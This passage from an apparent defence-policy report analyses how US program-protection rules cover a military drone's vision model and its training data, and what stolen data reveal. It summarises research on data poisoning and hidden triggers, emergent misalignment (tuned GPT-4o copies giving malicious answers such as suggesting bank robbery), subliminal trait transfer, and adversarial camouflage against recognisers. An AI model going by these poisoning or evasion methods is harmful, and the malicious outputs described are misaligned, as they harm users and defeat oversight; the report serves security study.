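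The better reading of the current text is that the drone's frames are not CPI, given that DoD wrote it with reverse engineering in mind. But DoD does not name training data among its exclusions, and the words "not limited to" leave room for a dataset that clearly contributes to technical advantage. Woods listed that phrase among the gaps in the 2015 instruction because it may add to the confusion. The NDIA's 2012 proposal named data among the components that could be CPI, so the frames would probably have qualified under it.

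Woods came close to an official answer in the same 2023 talk, though only on a conference slide, which is not policy. The slide, on where CPI exists in a working system, has the line "User and/or Sensor Data is not CPI", with a note that such data may be classified. By that definition, the video in a captured drone's memory is not CPI. It is less clear whether a training set is, because people have selected, cleaned and labelled the sensor data in it. The slide doesn't mention machine learning or model weights.

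The drone programme's design is largely public and its starting model is free to download, so whatever makes the recogniser better than commercial products comes mostly from the programme's own frames. Staff looking for CPI would identify the weights but not the frames that made them valuable. Under the 2015 instruction, DoD prepares a counterintelligence support plan, which coordinates help against foreign spies, for contractor sites that hold CPI. A labelling firm that held only frames would not get a plan on that ground.

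The team's training methods are harder to classify. DAU says that a production process can be CPI if it is unique to the United States, has no substitute and is critical to performance. The guidebook excludes manufacturing details, and Woods said that its next version would exclude processes as well. A training method is a kind of production process, so whether it counts as CPI depends on which guidance the engineer follows. This conflict will affect few drone teams, because most use public methods.

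The rules are clearer for a general model that the military buys and uses without changes. As unmodified commercial technology, it is not CPI, however much the forces rely on it. If the military tunes the model on its own examples, the new weights are no longer unmodified. But the exclusion does not specify how much change is enough, and a large model usually runs in a data centre rather than on a weapon, so the tuned model may still not count as CPI. An office that tunes a chatbot on a few hundred secret reports should assume that the result is worth protecting and use the classification rules to protect it.

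### What the information analysis adds

In the second analysis, staff decide how sensitive each kind of information is and who may have it. This analysis covers much of what the search for CPI leaves out. DoD's guidebook describes technical information as material that someone could use to design, build, operate, repair or copy military equipment, and its examples include computer software and "data sets". The labelled frames, the test pictures, the training code and any written account of how the team trains its models all fit that description.

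Staff first decide whether to classify the information. They can do so only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that somebody can identify or describe. If they classify it, the responsible official issues a classification guide as early as practical, telling everyone on the programme what to mark and how. Much technical information does not meet the standard for classification and is on unclassified networks. Staff treat it as controlled technical information and add a statement of who may receive it. DoD suggests that a programme with no classified information consider writing a similar guide. An Army engineer told DoD's auditors that he had no classification guide for his AI project.

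The markings create contractual duties. Under a standard clause, a contractor that keeps controlled technical information on its own network must protect it, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass the same duties to subcontractors whose work involves that information. These duties could extend to the drone programme's labelling firm, but only if someone marks the frames, or orders the contractor to mark them, before they leave the building.

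Staff have to judge whole collections as well as single files, as they do when listing the assets. In DoD's 2020 instruction, the concern is that a collection of unclassified information could allow an adversary to "compromise, counter, clone, or defeat" a military capability, or to save money and time. This test suits a training set much better than the definition of CPI does, because it applies wherever the frames are stored.

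However, this analysis doesn't set priorities. If staff classify the whole frame collection and the weights at the same level, they can't tell from the marking which one the programme should spend its next dollar protecting. The analysis also covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The original weights of a commercial model belong to the company that trained them, so the military may depend on an asset it has no power to classify.

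### What the analysis of mission-critical components adds

The third analysis concerns sabotage. Staff identify the functions the system needs to carry out its mission, trace them to the hardware and software that perform them, and find out who supplies those parts. DoD grades each function and component by the effect of its failure. Level I means total failure of the mission, level II serious or unacceptable degradation, level III partial and acceptable degradation, and level IV a negligible effect.

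In the drone, flight-control software would be level I, because without it the aircraft crashes. The recogniser might be level II. If it fails, the operator can still search the video by eye while the radio link works, but once jamming cuts the link, the drone can't follow anything. Woods quoted a definition under which a critical component must be, or contain, information technology, so a plain rotor blade would not count, even if the drone can't fly without it. That definition comes from an instruction that DoD reissued in February 2024, so a programme should check the newer text.

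This analysis covers commercial products. An unmodified commercial model can't be CPI, but it can be a level I component if a mission depends on it. The programme would then have to examine the supplier and look for weaknesses. For the drone, the suppliers include the chip maker, and it would be sensible to count whoever published the open-source model that the team started from. *Program Protection Planning (PPP) and System Security Engineering (SSE)*, which describes an Air Force process, requires every programme to address critical components and cybersecurity, whether or not it has any CPI.

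But a high criticality grade does not measure how much a thief would gain. The open-source base model may be vital to the drone but worth nothing to a thief, who can download it. Woods therefore advised keeping the search for critical components separate from the search for CPI. Sabotage of a critical component stops the mission, while theft of CPI erodes an advantage, and the two lists only partly overlap.

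This list also omits training data, since they aren't a component of the aircraft. The omission weakens protection even against sabotage, because poisoned frames could ruin a recogniser whose chip and code are sound. DoD's 2020 instruction partly fills this gap by requiring engineers to assess the engineering and test tools that support a system. On a natural reading, those tools include the computers that hold the frames and train the model.

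For the drone programme and a commercial model that it might also use, the three analyses would probably come out like this.

| Asset | CPI? | Sensitive information? | Mission-critical component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the aircraft | Yes, if the model exceeds a threshold | Probably | Yes |
| Weights on training computers and laptops | Arguable | Probably | No, but tampering there could reach the aircraft |
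| Labelled frames | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Test pictures, scores and known failures | No | Yes | No |
| Training methods | Arguable, if unique | Yes, if written down | No |
| Waypoints and stored video | No | Often | No |
| Ordinary commercial chip | No | No | Yes |
| Unmodified commercial model | No | Not usually | Yes, if the mission depends on it |

Whether the labelled frames count as critical depends on a single analysis. If staff forget to mark them, or judge each picture harmless without considering the collection as a whole, none of the three will reveal the mistake.

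### A British comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers how teams should govern, develop and check AI systems throughout their lives. It covers security alongside safety and ethics, but its main purpose is to make AI trustworthy rather than to identify the parts an enemy would most like to copy.

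For that, a British programme would rely more on the ordinary classification system, which has three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. The level depends on the damage that compromise would do, and serious damage to military capabilities is one of the standard grounds for Secret. When a defence contract involves sensitive material, the ministry can send the contractor a security aspects letter, which lists the sensitive parts of the work and the level of each. For the drone, the letter might put frames labelled with place and time at Secret, frames without those labels at Official, and the weights at whichever level the ministry thought matched the damage their loss would do.

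This resembles the American analysis of information more than the search for CPI. Its advantage is that assessors can ask the same question about damage for frames on a server and weights on an aircraft, without first considering where they are. But an engineer cannot tell from a classification level whether the chip needs protection against someone with a captured drone and a well-equipped laboratory, which is the problem the American definition of CPI was written to solve.

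## Why training data shapes what a model does

The labelled frames make the drone's recogniser better than a free one, yet they clearly count as critical in only one of DoD's three analyses. How much this matters depends on how far a model's behaviour follows from its training data. NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, partly for defence contractors. According to this guidance, models "learn their decision logic from data". But a thief who takes the data gets only the examples and still has to work out the logic.

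### Minimising the average error

Training is a search for the weights that make the model's average error over the training data as small as possible. The training program looks for the value of w that minimises

L(w) = (1/n) × [e(f(x₁, w), t₁) + e(f(x₂, w), t₂) + … + e(f(xₙ, w), tₙ)]

Here n is the number of labelled frames, x₁ is the first frame and t₁ is its label. The model with weights w gives the output f(x₁, w) for that frame. The loss function e measures how far the output is from the label. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. L(w) is the average loss over all n frames.

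In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the underlying aim of training as a small average error over all the data that the same source could produce. Nobody can collect all of that data, so the collected frames have to represent it all.

Common cases have the most influence on training because every frame counts equally towards the average error, which training tries to reduce. Suppose the drone programme has 10,000 frames, of which 9,000 show summer, 900 autumn and 100 winter. The average error is then 0.9 times the summer error, plus 0.09 times the autumn error, plus 0.01 times the winter error. If a change to the weights lowers the summer error by 0.02 and raises the winter error by 1, it takes 0.018 off the average and adds 0.01. The change would therefore reduce the average error by 0.008,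 even though it makes the model much worse in snow.

The training data contain no frames from spring, so a wrong answer about a tank in spring mud adds nothing to the summed training error. The finished model will still produce an answer, because its arithmetic runs on any picture, but the data do nothing to make that answer a good one.

A model doesn't always get rare cases wrong. A large network has enough weights to get nearly every training frame right, including the hundred in snow, but it may do so by picking up details peculiar to those hundred frames, which don't help with new snowy scenes. Engineers can also count each winter frame ten times, or add copies of summer frames with artificial snow. They usually write these choices into the training code, so a thief who has only the original frames doesn't see them.

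### Tanks in the desert

A smaller collection shows how a bad rule can score well. It has 1,000 pictures of tanks and 1,000 of trucks, taken in two kinds of terrain.

| | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 950 | 50 |
| Trucks | 50 | 950 |

The rule "desert means tank, forest means truck" is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures, or 95%, without using the vehicle at all, but it is wrong on all 50 tanks in forest. An ordinary test might not reveal this problem, because test pictures set aside at random will have roughly the same proportions as the rest, and the rule will again score about 95%. A separate set of difficult cases, like the one Avengers built, would reveal the problem if the set contained enough tanks among trees.

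Whether training produces the background rule depends on what else is in the pictures. Suppose many of the vehicles are distant or half hidden, and the best rule based on shape gets only 1,800 of the 2,000 pictures right. If each mistake counts as one, the shape rule has an average error of 0.10 and the background rule has 0.05, so training favours the background rule.

A real network can use both the background and the vehicle's shape, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In this collection, a forest picture is 19 times as likely to show a truck as a tank. Suppose the visible shape is ten times as common in pictures of tanks as in pictures of trucks. The combined odds are still 19 to 10 in favour of a truck, so a model that had learned these proportions would label the vehicle a truck. In the desert, the same shape would give odds of 190 to 1 in favour of a tank. The model will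 therefore identify a tank in the forest only if its shape is unusually clear.

Mistakes of this sort happen in practice. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn round the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer well in the training pictures, but it would be absent when the model had to make the diagnosis itself.

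Anyone with the tank and truck pictures could foresee the weakness by sorting them into four piles and counting, without access to the model. But the count can't show whether the model learned to rely on the background. If the vehicle's shape is clear in all 2,000 pictures, a rule based on shape would classify every one correctly and outperform a rule based on background. The public model that the team started from may already have been good at recognising shapes. Or an engineer may have noticed the 50 tanks against the less common background and made each count 19 times in training. Someone who stole only the pictures could therefore make a good guess about where to park tanks to fool the model, but would have no proof that it would work.

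### Predicting a model from its examples

Researchers have tested directly how much the list of training examples reveals about a model. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They picked half of the photographs at random, trained a small network on them, and recorded its margin on each test picture, meaning its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. They repeated this with 300,000 random halves. For each test picture, they then fitted a formula to the results:

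predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ₅₀₀₀₀s₅₀₀₀₀

In this formula, s₁ is 1 if the first training photograph was in the chosen half and 0 otherwise. The number θ₁ is how much that photograph's presence raises or lowers the margin, and θ₀ is a constant. They called such a formula a datamodel. Its only inputs are which photographs the network trained on, not what those photographs show.

The formula is crude, since it only adds up the effects of single photographs, but it worked well. For halves not used to fit it, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 networks trained on the same half. The photographs with the largest effects usually looked like the test picture. The method also worked on satellite images, which are closer to the images a military recogniser processes. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of training images, the correlation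 between the predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images.

Some answers depended on very few training examples. For about half of a sample of 300 test pictures, removing 200 to 250 chosen photographs from the 50,000 used for training was enough to make newly trained networks wrong on average. For a fifth of the pictures, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Mislabelling photographs had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 false labels were enough for about half of the test pictures. A saboteur who poisons a large collection by changing a few dozen labels can therefore often decide how the model classifies one particular picture.

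A thief could not easily repeat this on the drone. A datamodel predicts the average result of many training runs, but the drone's recogniser came from a single run. Ilyas and colleagues also knew the exact training recipe, because it was their own, and they needed 300,000 runs. Each of their networks took about 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight graphics chips could train 40,000 a day, so the full set took about a week's computing. If the drone's recogniser took one chip an hour to train, the same number of runs would occupy that chip for 34 years. A government with a thousand chips could finish in under two weeks, but its datamodel would still predict the results of its own recipe, which may differ from the one used for the drone.

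### Mistakes that models share

If the data largely determine behaviour, separate models trained on the same data should often fail on the same pictures. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers with a wide range of designs, all built for ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. Across the 2,145 possible pairs, the two models were either both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the pictures.

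Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two models were each wrong on a quarter of the pictures and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 56% of the pictures and both wrong on 6%, so they would agree on about 62%. Mania and colleagues calculated the same average for their pairs, assuming independent mistakes. Shared training data probably explain part of the gap between 62% and 85%, but not necessarily all of it, because some photographs are blurred, crowded or wrongly labelled, and any model would get them wrong. Two models that are both wrong also count as agreeing, even though they may have given different wrong answers.

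*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often language models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions and two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design (where the designs were known). More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

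One plausible reason is that the leading companies train on much of the same text, but Kim and colleagues did not measure training data, so their study can't separate this from other causes. Their random baseline also overstates the overlap, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In a later experiment, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a more modest overlap. They used the internal activity of 15 open models to read each model's judgement of whether claims were true. The correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 between families, where zero means no connection. Buying from a different supplier therefore reduces the overlap but leaves most of it.

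Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there is often only one "best" model for any set of data, and that if every system in an armed force used that model, the force would have a single point of failure. The evidence on shared mistakes supports their concern, but their premise of a single best model is weaker, because the same data can usually produce many models that score equally well.

### Equally good models that behave differently

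Many different sets of weights can give a model about the same average error on data like the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call training underspecified when this happens. Training produces one of these sets, and which one may depend on something as arbitrary as the weights' random starting values.

Researchers trained 50 copies of one network design on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The copies performed almost equally well in ordinary tests, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. But two copies gave different answers on an average of 16% of the ordinary test pictures and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. A fairer comparison includes only the types of object that appear in both collections,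 for which disagreement rose from about 25% to 51%. Part of this increase arises because the ObjectNet pictures are harder. The copies were right on only 26% of them, and two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

Average accuracy varied much less between copies than individual answers did. On ObjectNet, its standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so someone who had trained one copy could have predicted quite precisely how often another would fail, but not how it would label a particular chair. Accuracy varied more under some conditions, such as on heavily pixelated pictures, where it averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Drone video of a distant vehicle can look similarly pixelated.

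A medical example in the same paper is closer to the drone's situation. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values, this time for the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between models on a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set. In two models they compared in detail, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was almost the same on the four familiar types of camera, but differed on the new type. If the drone programme fitted a new infrared sensor, a thief with last year's frames could expect problems, but could not tell from the frames alone what kind.

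Copies disagree less when they start from a larger pretrained model. When the team adapted a network that had already trained on a much bigger collection, pairs of copies disagreed on 9% of the familiar objects and 25% of the same types of object in ObjectNet. The drone's recogniser also starts from a pretrained model, so its copies might be more alike than the first 50 networks were, but testing is needed to find out how much.

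### Narrow data with broad effects

In large general models, a small set of examples can change behaviour far outside their subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers, including some about harming people, to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

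OpenAI researchers confirmed and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either good or bad answers. Bad answers in every field made the model broadly malicious, while good answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. When the team mixed good and bad examples, mild effects appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

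The leading explanation is that the small dataset brings out something the model already contains. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona", that was stronger in every misaligned copy. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies improved their answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents of the kind used in early training for the source of similar patterns in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, the 6,000 examples select a character that the model learned from a far larger body of text, and a thief who stole only the examples would not have that text.

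The training objective may explain why the effect spreads. A model could learn to give bad answers in one field only, but Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment reaches a lower loss, or average error, than this narrower solution. Training that minimises loss would therefore tend to produce general misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of such broad effects as still contested.

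The effect is also less dependable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it completely while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. So whether a given dataset produces a misaligned model can depend on when training stops.

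The effect of training examples can also depend on the length of the answers, and it may differ between starting models. Wang and colleagues almost entirely realigned a misaligned copy with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similarly quick fix depended largely on the length of the training answers and became much less reliable once the lengths matched. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

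Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, shows this even more clearly. They started with a "teacher" model that had some trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher generated lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. When they trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the lists, the student acquired the trait too. When teacher and student came from different original models, the student generally did not acquire the trait.

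Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the shared origin matters, using small open models whose starting weights and order of training data they could compare. They trained teachers to favour an animal and then measured how likely the students were to name it. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students named the animal with a higher probability than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, 19% of the students exceeded that level, and the median increase was 0.8 points. A few of these students still changed a great deal, so a shared origin makes the transfer much stronger but is not required for it.

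The team also found that part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies, the lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models. A person could read thousands of such lists and never guess that they were about an animal. To find out what the lists do, a thief would have to train a model on them, preferably one with the same base model as the teacher. This is a second reason to protect the name of the base model, besides the weaknesses that the finished model may inherit from it.

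### Effects that do not add up

The formula in *Datamodels* adds up the effects of individual training examples. This seems to work for random halves of one collection, in which the mixture of pictures hardly changes. It can fail badly when the mixture changes, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed with a small network that reads handwritten digits.

Researchers took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a small white patch to one corner of each, and labelled them all "7". They trained a network on these together with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. To test whether it had learned that a patch means 7, they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network called only 9.8% of these a 7, so the poisoned examples looked nearly harmless. But when the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training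 set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The clean pictures probably raised the figure by removing an ambiguity. In the first training set, every low digit had both a patch and the label "7", so either the shape of the digit or the patch could explain the label. The clean low digits had no patch and were not labelled "7", which left the patch as the explanation. Adding 9,000 more examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced the figure to 6.2%, so the increase did not come simply from having more data.

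The same thing happened in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. They offer a simple formula for the share of the trait that passes to the student:

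R = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the student's tendency to stay unchanged. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give R = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1/1.315, or 76%. These are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the team chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match is not an independent test. The formula also does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can sometimes work without clean data.

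Clean data do not always have this effect. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues review, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, however much clean text surrounded them. In another study, clean examples nearly stopped a trait from passing. Clarke and colleagues' own experiments used small models and poison they made themselves. Still, one clear counterexample shows that nobody can safely judge a batch of data on its own. If the drone programme's labelling firm returned a suspicious batch, testing a model trained only on that batch could miss a trigger that would appear once the engineers added the rest of the collection. Similarly, a thief who stole one firm's share of the frames could misjudge what they contributed to the finished model.

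A model's instructions also affect its behaviour, even when its weights stay the same. Clarke and colleagues trained a model partly on examples of cheating, in which the instructions said that its only goal was to pass an automatic grading program. After training, 15.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under those instructions, compared with 4.5% under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that several common remedies produce a similar split, in which the model behaves well in standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original training data. A thief who had those data would know better than most testers which prompts are likely to trigger the misbehaviour.

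### How much a thief could predict

A thief with the whole labelled collection for a small recogniser like the drone's could be certain that the model cannot identify a new type of rocket launcher if none of the labels cover it. The model may still draw a box round the launcher, but it will label it as something else.

A thief who has the training data can make good guesses about where the model is weak by looking for conditions that are rare or missing. If the collection has 40,000 frames of tanks in summer fields and 12 of tanks in snow, the model probably does worse in snow, and the thief could infer this without seeing the drone. The guess is more reliable for a broad condition than for a narrow one, because the average error over many snowy pictures varies less between training runs than the result on any single picture. It is less reliable if the thief doesn't know how the engineers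 weighted the frames, or doesn't know the base model, whose earlier training may have included plenty of snow.

A thief can't tell from the data alone whether a particular net will hide a particular tank from the model now deployed. To find out, the thief needs to test the net against either that model or a surrogate trained on the stolen frames.

A large general model is much less predictable. The examples a military office uses to tune a commercial model show which subjects the office cares about, and the tuned model will probably answer questions on those subjects in a similar style. Its behaviour on everything else depends mostly on the supplier's data, later rounds of tuning and the standing instructions, and a thief who has only the tuning examples has none of these. Someone who read 6,000 pieces of bad advice on car maintenance would probably not have predicted that a model tuned on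 them would suggest robbing a bank, and researchers still can't reliably say in advance which models will react that way.

None of these experiments used military imagery, and none measured how well an outsider with only the data could predict a model's failures. The drone programme could run that test itself with few resources. It could give the frames to a few engineers who have not worked on the recogniser, ask them to list the conditions in which they expect it to fail, and compare their list with the results on the difficult test pictures.

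## What an adversary gains from stolen training data

An adversary that has the drone programme's frames can train a surrogate model on them and search it for weaknesses. It can also work out which conditions the frames don't cover, build its own vehicle recogniser, or study the pictures and labels for secrets. Most research has focused on surrogates, which are useful only if the real model makes many of the same mistakes.

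### Practising on a surrogate

Suppose a thief photographs its own vehicles under 1,000 combinations of paint, netting and background. The drone's model and the surrogate would each misclassify 10% of the pictures, but the thief can see only the surrogate's mistakes. Their value to the thief depends on how many of them the drone's model would also make.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
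|---|---|---|
| Pictures that fool the surrogate | 100 | 100 |
| Pictures that fool the drone | 100 | 100 |
| Pictures that fool both | 10 (1% of all) | 60 (6% of all) |
| Chance that a picture fools the drone, if it fools the surrogate | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a picture fools the drone, if it doesn't fool the surrogate | 10% | 4.4% |

If the errors are independent, the surrogate doesn't help the thief, who would do just as well picking a disguise at random. With the overlap in errors, a disguise that fools the surrogate has a 60% chance of fooling the drone. The thief still can't tell which disguises will work, and may not want to risk an air-defence launcher on those odds.

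Separately trained models share many ordinary mistakes. But an attacker can also alter a picture until the surrogate gets it wrong, creating an adversarial example. It is less obvious why an alteration designed against one model should work on another.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), three years before the datamodel experiments. They define a feature as any rule that turns a picture into a number. Suppose the label t is +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck, and g(x) is a feature's value for picture x. The feature is useful if the average of t × g(x) over the data is above zero, because its value then tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change it can to every picture.

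For example, a vehicle's outline might score 0.6 on this measure, and a faint texture that nobody notices might score 0.5. Suppose small changes to the pixels can lower the outline's score by at most 0.1, but can lower the texture's by 0.8. The outline still indicates the right answer, while the texture's score can fall to −0.3, which means it indicates the wrong one. Training a model reduces its average error, and both features help with that, so the model will normally use both.

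To show that such fragile features exist, the team slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10 so that a standard network misclassified each one, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new collection would look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. The team trained new networks on these photographs alone and tested them on ordinary ones with correct labels.

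The networks got 63.3% right when the team had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when it had always swapped each class for the same other one. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% result is lower but more convincing, because everything a person could see in those training pictures pointed to the wrong answer, so the networks must have learned from something people can't see.

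If two models learn the same fragile features, an alteration that exploits those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the second mislabelled collection. Attacks built against the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that collection. Five designs is a small sample. The paper also mentions work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't use such features and don't transfer, so the explanation covers many attacks but not all.

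The explanation also implies a limit on what an adversary gains from theft. Fragile features are common to pictures of the same kind of scene rather than specific to one file, and attacks transfer even between models trained on separately collected pictures. The drone's adversary owns the vehicles and can film them with its own aircraft, so stealing the frames helps only to the extent that a surrogate model trained on them produces more effective attacks than one trained on its own footage.

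### How much the stolen data add

RAND measured that difference in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022). Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with altered pictures, varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker has | Target's accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
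|---|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% | 55 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Design only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data and design | 10% | 63 |
| The weights themselves | 8% | 65 |

Stolen training data alone added two points to the damage, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance in training. For an attacker who already knew the design, the data added five points, which brought the damage most of the way to the level reached with the weights. The second comparison is more relevant to the drone because its design is largely public.

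The attack did great damage even without inside knowledge. The team suggests that the attacker's own data produced a near copy of the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. When they blurred the attacker's pictures to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. Military footage can differ much more than this blurring did. Ukraine's models, for example, became much less useful when the vehicles stopped passing the roadside cameras. Stolen frames may therefore be worth more to a thief than RAND's figures suggest, though the test can't show how much more.

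Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that DoD run similar tests on its own models. They also advise DoD to prioritise protecting weights and training data. That advice goes further than their numbers support, and one of their notes calls the attacker's advantage from such details minor. The advice makes more sense as a way to make attacks more expensive, because an attacker without the data has to collect and label its own.

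### From the laboratory to the desert

In that experiment the attacker could change every pixel of a picture after the camera had taken it, but someone hiding a tank can change only the tank and the ground around it. RAND therefore drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some runs the Jeep carried large printed patterns designed to confuse a recognition model, and the team also laid patterns on the ground.

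The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three models. Adding the patterns to pictures digitally reduced detection almost to zero. In the real footage, the patterns sometimes stopped the models from locating the Jeep correctly at low altitude, but they failed above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera couldn't capture them clearly. The team estimated that patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to work against surveillance aircraft at much greater distances.

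RAND concluded that these attacks pose less risk to DoD than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model, can't choose the camera's angle or distance, and has to fool several sensors at once if the defender combines them. Once the defender notices the attack, it can retrain the model. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, and that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find a conventional cyberattack more practical.

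Stolen frames would remove only some of these obstacles. They would supply much of the missing knowledge, but that may not be enough, since the Jeep's patterns failed at a distance even though the attacker knew the models completely. The frames would show the heights and angles from which the drone usually films, so the thief could design for those. If the collection includes infrared pictures, the thief could train a surrogate for that sensor, but would still need a physical covering that fools both sensors.

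Two of RAND's arguments apply less well to the small drone. The drone flies much lower than a surveillance aircraft, and although it would usually search from more than 30 metres away, it might come closer to follow a vehicle. RAND also calculated that even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, video at 30 frames per second would give the model a correct sighting every 3.3 seconds. That calculation treats each frame as independent, but a net that hides a tank in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the real gaps between sightings could be much longer.

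The study covered only attempts to hide and left decoys for later work. It also concentrated on finely detailed patterns, which blur with distance. Mud, large nets and unusual surroundings don't depend on fine detail, and the stolen frames may show which of these the model was not trained on.

### Conditions the frames leave out

An adversary can find these gaps with little more than a count of the frames. If the drone programme covers 20 vehicle types, four seasons, five kinds of terrain, two cameras and three height ranges, there are 2,400 combinations. A collection of 100,000 frames would average 42 per combination, but real collections are very uneven because units film where they fight. Hundreds of combinations might have no frames.

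A combination with no frames isn't necessarily a weakness, but the thief can test the most promising gaps on a surrogate model, then try a few at the front and see whether the drones still find the vehicles. Without the stolen frames, it would have to start with all 2,400 combinations.

The programme can make the same count and collect frames to fill the gaps, so the thief gains most from weaknesses that the programme hasn't looked for or can't fix quickly.

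The adversary also knows where its own vehicles were, which the programme's labellers don't. If it hid six tanks in a wood and the labels on a frame of that wood mark only two, four of the disguises fooled a trained person. They may well have fooled the model too, because it was trained to treat those tanks as trees. An adversary could collect successful disguises this way without knowing any machine learning.

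### A shortcut to the same ability

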